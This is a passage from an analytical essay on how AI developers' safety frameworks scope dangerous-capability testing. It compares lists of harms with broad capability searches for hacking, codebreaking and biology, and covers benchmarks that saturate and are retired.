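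It is hard to say how much of this was due to the list, because OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which would have been a reason to tighten security under any policy. The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees it. In the same August announcement, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework provides. Still, the threshold meant that OpenAI had to make a specific decision, and it had written down the consequences in advance. Anthropic had to work out what to decide and what the consequences would be after it saw what Mythos Preview could do.

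### Which by-product skills the lists would have caught

A list of harms applies no matter how a model gained a skill. The table shows whether each framework would have prompted a test for three of the skills discussed earlier.

| Skill | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Codebreaking | No | Only as part of hacking | Only as part of hacking | Not listed, but open-ended testing might find it |
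| Biological knowledge useful for weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top left entry describes Anthropic's policy, but the company tested for hacking anyway. The bottom row applies to general-purpose models. None of these frameworks governs the Arc Institute, for example, which chose on its own to leave human viruses out of Evo 2's training data.

Codebreaking is the clearest gap. OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking includes automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Neither the attack on HAWK nor the one on seven-round AES would have counted, because no deployed system used HAWK and the AES attack is far too slow to use. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure immediate danger, but a model that can break an unused signature scheme might also be able to break one that browsers rely on. A test limited to usable attacks would detect the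 skill only after it had become dangerous.

Anthropic's policy may also cover codebreaking through its threshold for automated research, which applies to any field where fast progress could threaten international security. Cryptography is arguably such a field. But Anthropic currently tests for automated research only in AI, partly because it is easier to assess there than in other fields, so a skill can fall under the policy in principle without being tested for.

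### Three ways to set the scope

Developers could base their tests on what they trained the model to do, follow a fixed list of harms, or test broadly whenever the model's general capability rises.

The easiest approach is to test the skills that training targeted, because the developer already knows what they are and usually has tests for them to check whether the training worked. Knowing that training has changed is also useful, because the change can make forecasts from general scores unreliable. A developer that adds attack exercises to reinforcement learning, for example, should test for hacking.

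However, a developer that used only this approach would miss every by-product skill. Anthropic says it avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks, so it would not have tested the model for hacking. It would then have released the model without knowing that it could write working browser exploits and needed safeguards.

A fixed list of harms would have prevented that mistake. The main argument for a short list is that it concentrates effort where the harm would be greatest. OpenAI believes that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm, and says it sets a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention. Testers can also work out what to measure from a specific threat. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the process into five stages and has experts write tests for each one. Without a threat in mind, testers would struggle to say which of a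 model's thousands of biological abilities matter.

The main difficulty with this approach is the expertise it requires. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated tests, specialists who questioned the model, and trials in which people with biology PhDs tried to construct the same scenarios that experts had used to assess the model. Few organizations could do that for dozens of risks. The tests for a listed harm may also be inadequate, for example because they are entirely in English or stop too soon.

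Testing only for listed dangers misses any harm that the list's writers did not foresee. Anthropic made a similar argument when it stopped committing to particular tests in 2024, writing that "predefined tests may miss emerging risks". It wanted freedom to choose new tests for the dangers on its list, but the argument applies at least as strongly to dangers that nobody has listed.

Testing broadly when a model's general capability rises is the best way to find unexpected skills. If by-product skills come from general progress, testers should look for them after a model has improved a lot, without assuming where they will appear. Testers could give the model open research problems in many fields, or let specialists explore it without a script.

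A large company could afford the computing. The HAWK and AES projects each cost about $100,000, so similar searches in 20 fields would cost about $2 million. Checking the results would be harder. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack. If each of the 20 fields produced one claim equally hard to check, the checking would take almost 40 person-months.

A broad search also produces false alarms. Suppose a developer tests for 100 skills, and each test has a 5% chance of indicating danger where there is none. It should expect about 5 false alarms, and the chance of having at least one is

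1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

Experts would have to investigate each alarm, probably while the company was waiting to release the model. Anthropic has already lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones.

Broad testing can also miss dangerous skills, because a model can improve at one skill without becoming more capable overall. In its summary of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, Anthropic (2026) reports that it gave the model only automated tests for biological and chemical risks, without expert testers or human trials, because the model was not at the frontier. Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Claude Opus 5 on most tests, but it did better than both Opus 5 and the much stronger Claude Mythos 5.1 on the part of one biology test that involved predicting the properties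 of RNA sequences. The result was not alarming, because Haiku 5.5 could not turn those predictions into good designs, but it shows that a low general score doesn't guarantee a low score on every relevant skill.

Much of the disagreement between supporters of narrow and broad testing comes down to how well people can predict where dangerous skills will appear. The chance that a developer finds a given dangerous skill is roughly

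chance of finding it = chance that the tests cover it × chance that a test detects it.

Suppose a short list covers 60% of dangerous skills and thorough tests detect 90% of those, while a broad search covers 95% but its shallow tests detect only 40% of those. The list would find 54% of all dangerous skills (0.60 × 0.90), and the broad search would find 38% (0.95 × 0.40). If the list covered only 40%, it would find 36%, slightly fewer than the broad search. These numbers are invented, and the calculation counts all dangerous skills equally. In practice, some are far more dangerous than others, which favors a list of the worst harms.

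So far, lists seem to have covered the most serious by-products fairly well. Most included hacking and biology before models became good at either. Codebreaking was the exception, and it has not yet caused any harm. This supports spending most of the effort on listed harms and using a less intensive broad search to decide what to add. The broad search could follow either a large rise in general capability or a major change in training, since watching for only one could miss skills produced by the other. Its tests would only need to identify skills that deserve a thorough test, not prove that a model was dangerous.

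### When a saturated test drops out

A developer can end up measuring a narrower range of skills even if its framework keeps the same list of harms. The list includes broad categories such as hacking, but the developer can measure only the skills for which it has useful tests. Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, developers have good reason to drop it. The category stays on the list, so a reader of the framework wouldn't see that the testing had narrowed.

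Anthropic, for example, stopped using CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known flaws. Opus 4.8 scored only 4.3 points below Mythos Preview on CyberGym, but 62 points below it at producing full exploits on the Firefox test. Someone who relied on CyberGym would have thought the models almost equally dangerous, so it made sense to use testers' time on harder exploit tests instead.

But CyberGym also measured how well a model can reproduce flaws in programs other than browsers, which the harder tests mostly don't. Two of the harder tests that Anthropic used for Opus 5 cover only browser software. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on CyberGym than its predecessor, despite being better at finding flaws without guidance. The test could just as easily have revealed an unexpected improvement in another small model.

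A benchmark that is too easy for the best models can still be useful for testing cheaper ones, which more people use and which are often tested less thoroughly. Even Mythos Preview did not solve about 250 of CyberGym's tasks. These may include tasks that would reveal a new skill, though some may be faulty.

Saturation also makes other risks harder to test for. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most objective tests, so the company relied more on trends in past scores and on reports from staff who used the model. It described the trends as noisy and the reports as subjective. Staff are also more likely to notice improvements in skills they use at work. Anthropic's engineers would quickly notice if a model got better at programming, but few would have a reason to ask it to break a cipher.

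Developers can drop a test without changing their frameworks. Anthropic's policy does not prescribe particular tests, because the company found that its most accurate ones changed too often. That flexibility is useful, but it means outsiders can learn of a retired test only by comparing one system card with the next. Developers could state which skill each retired test measured and which current test, if any, still covers it. They could also keep running the old tests on their smaller models, where automated scoring means this takes little work.
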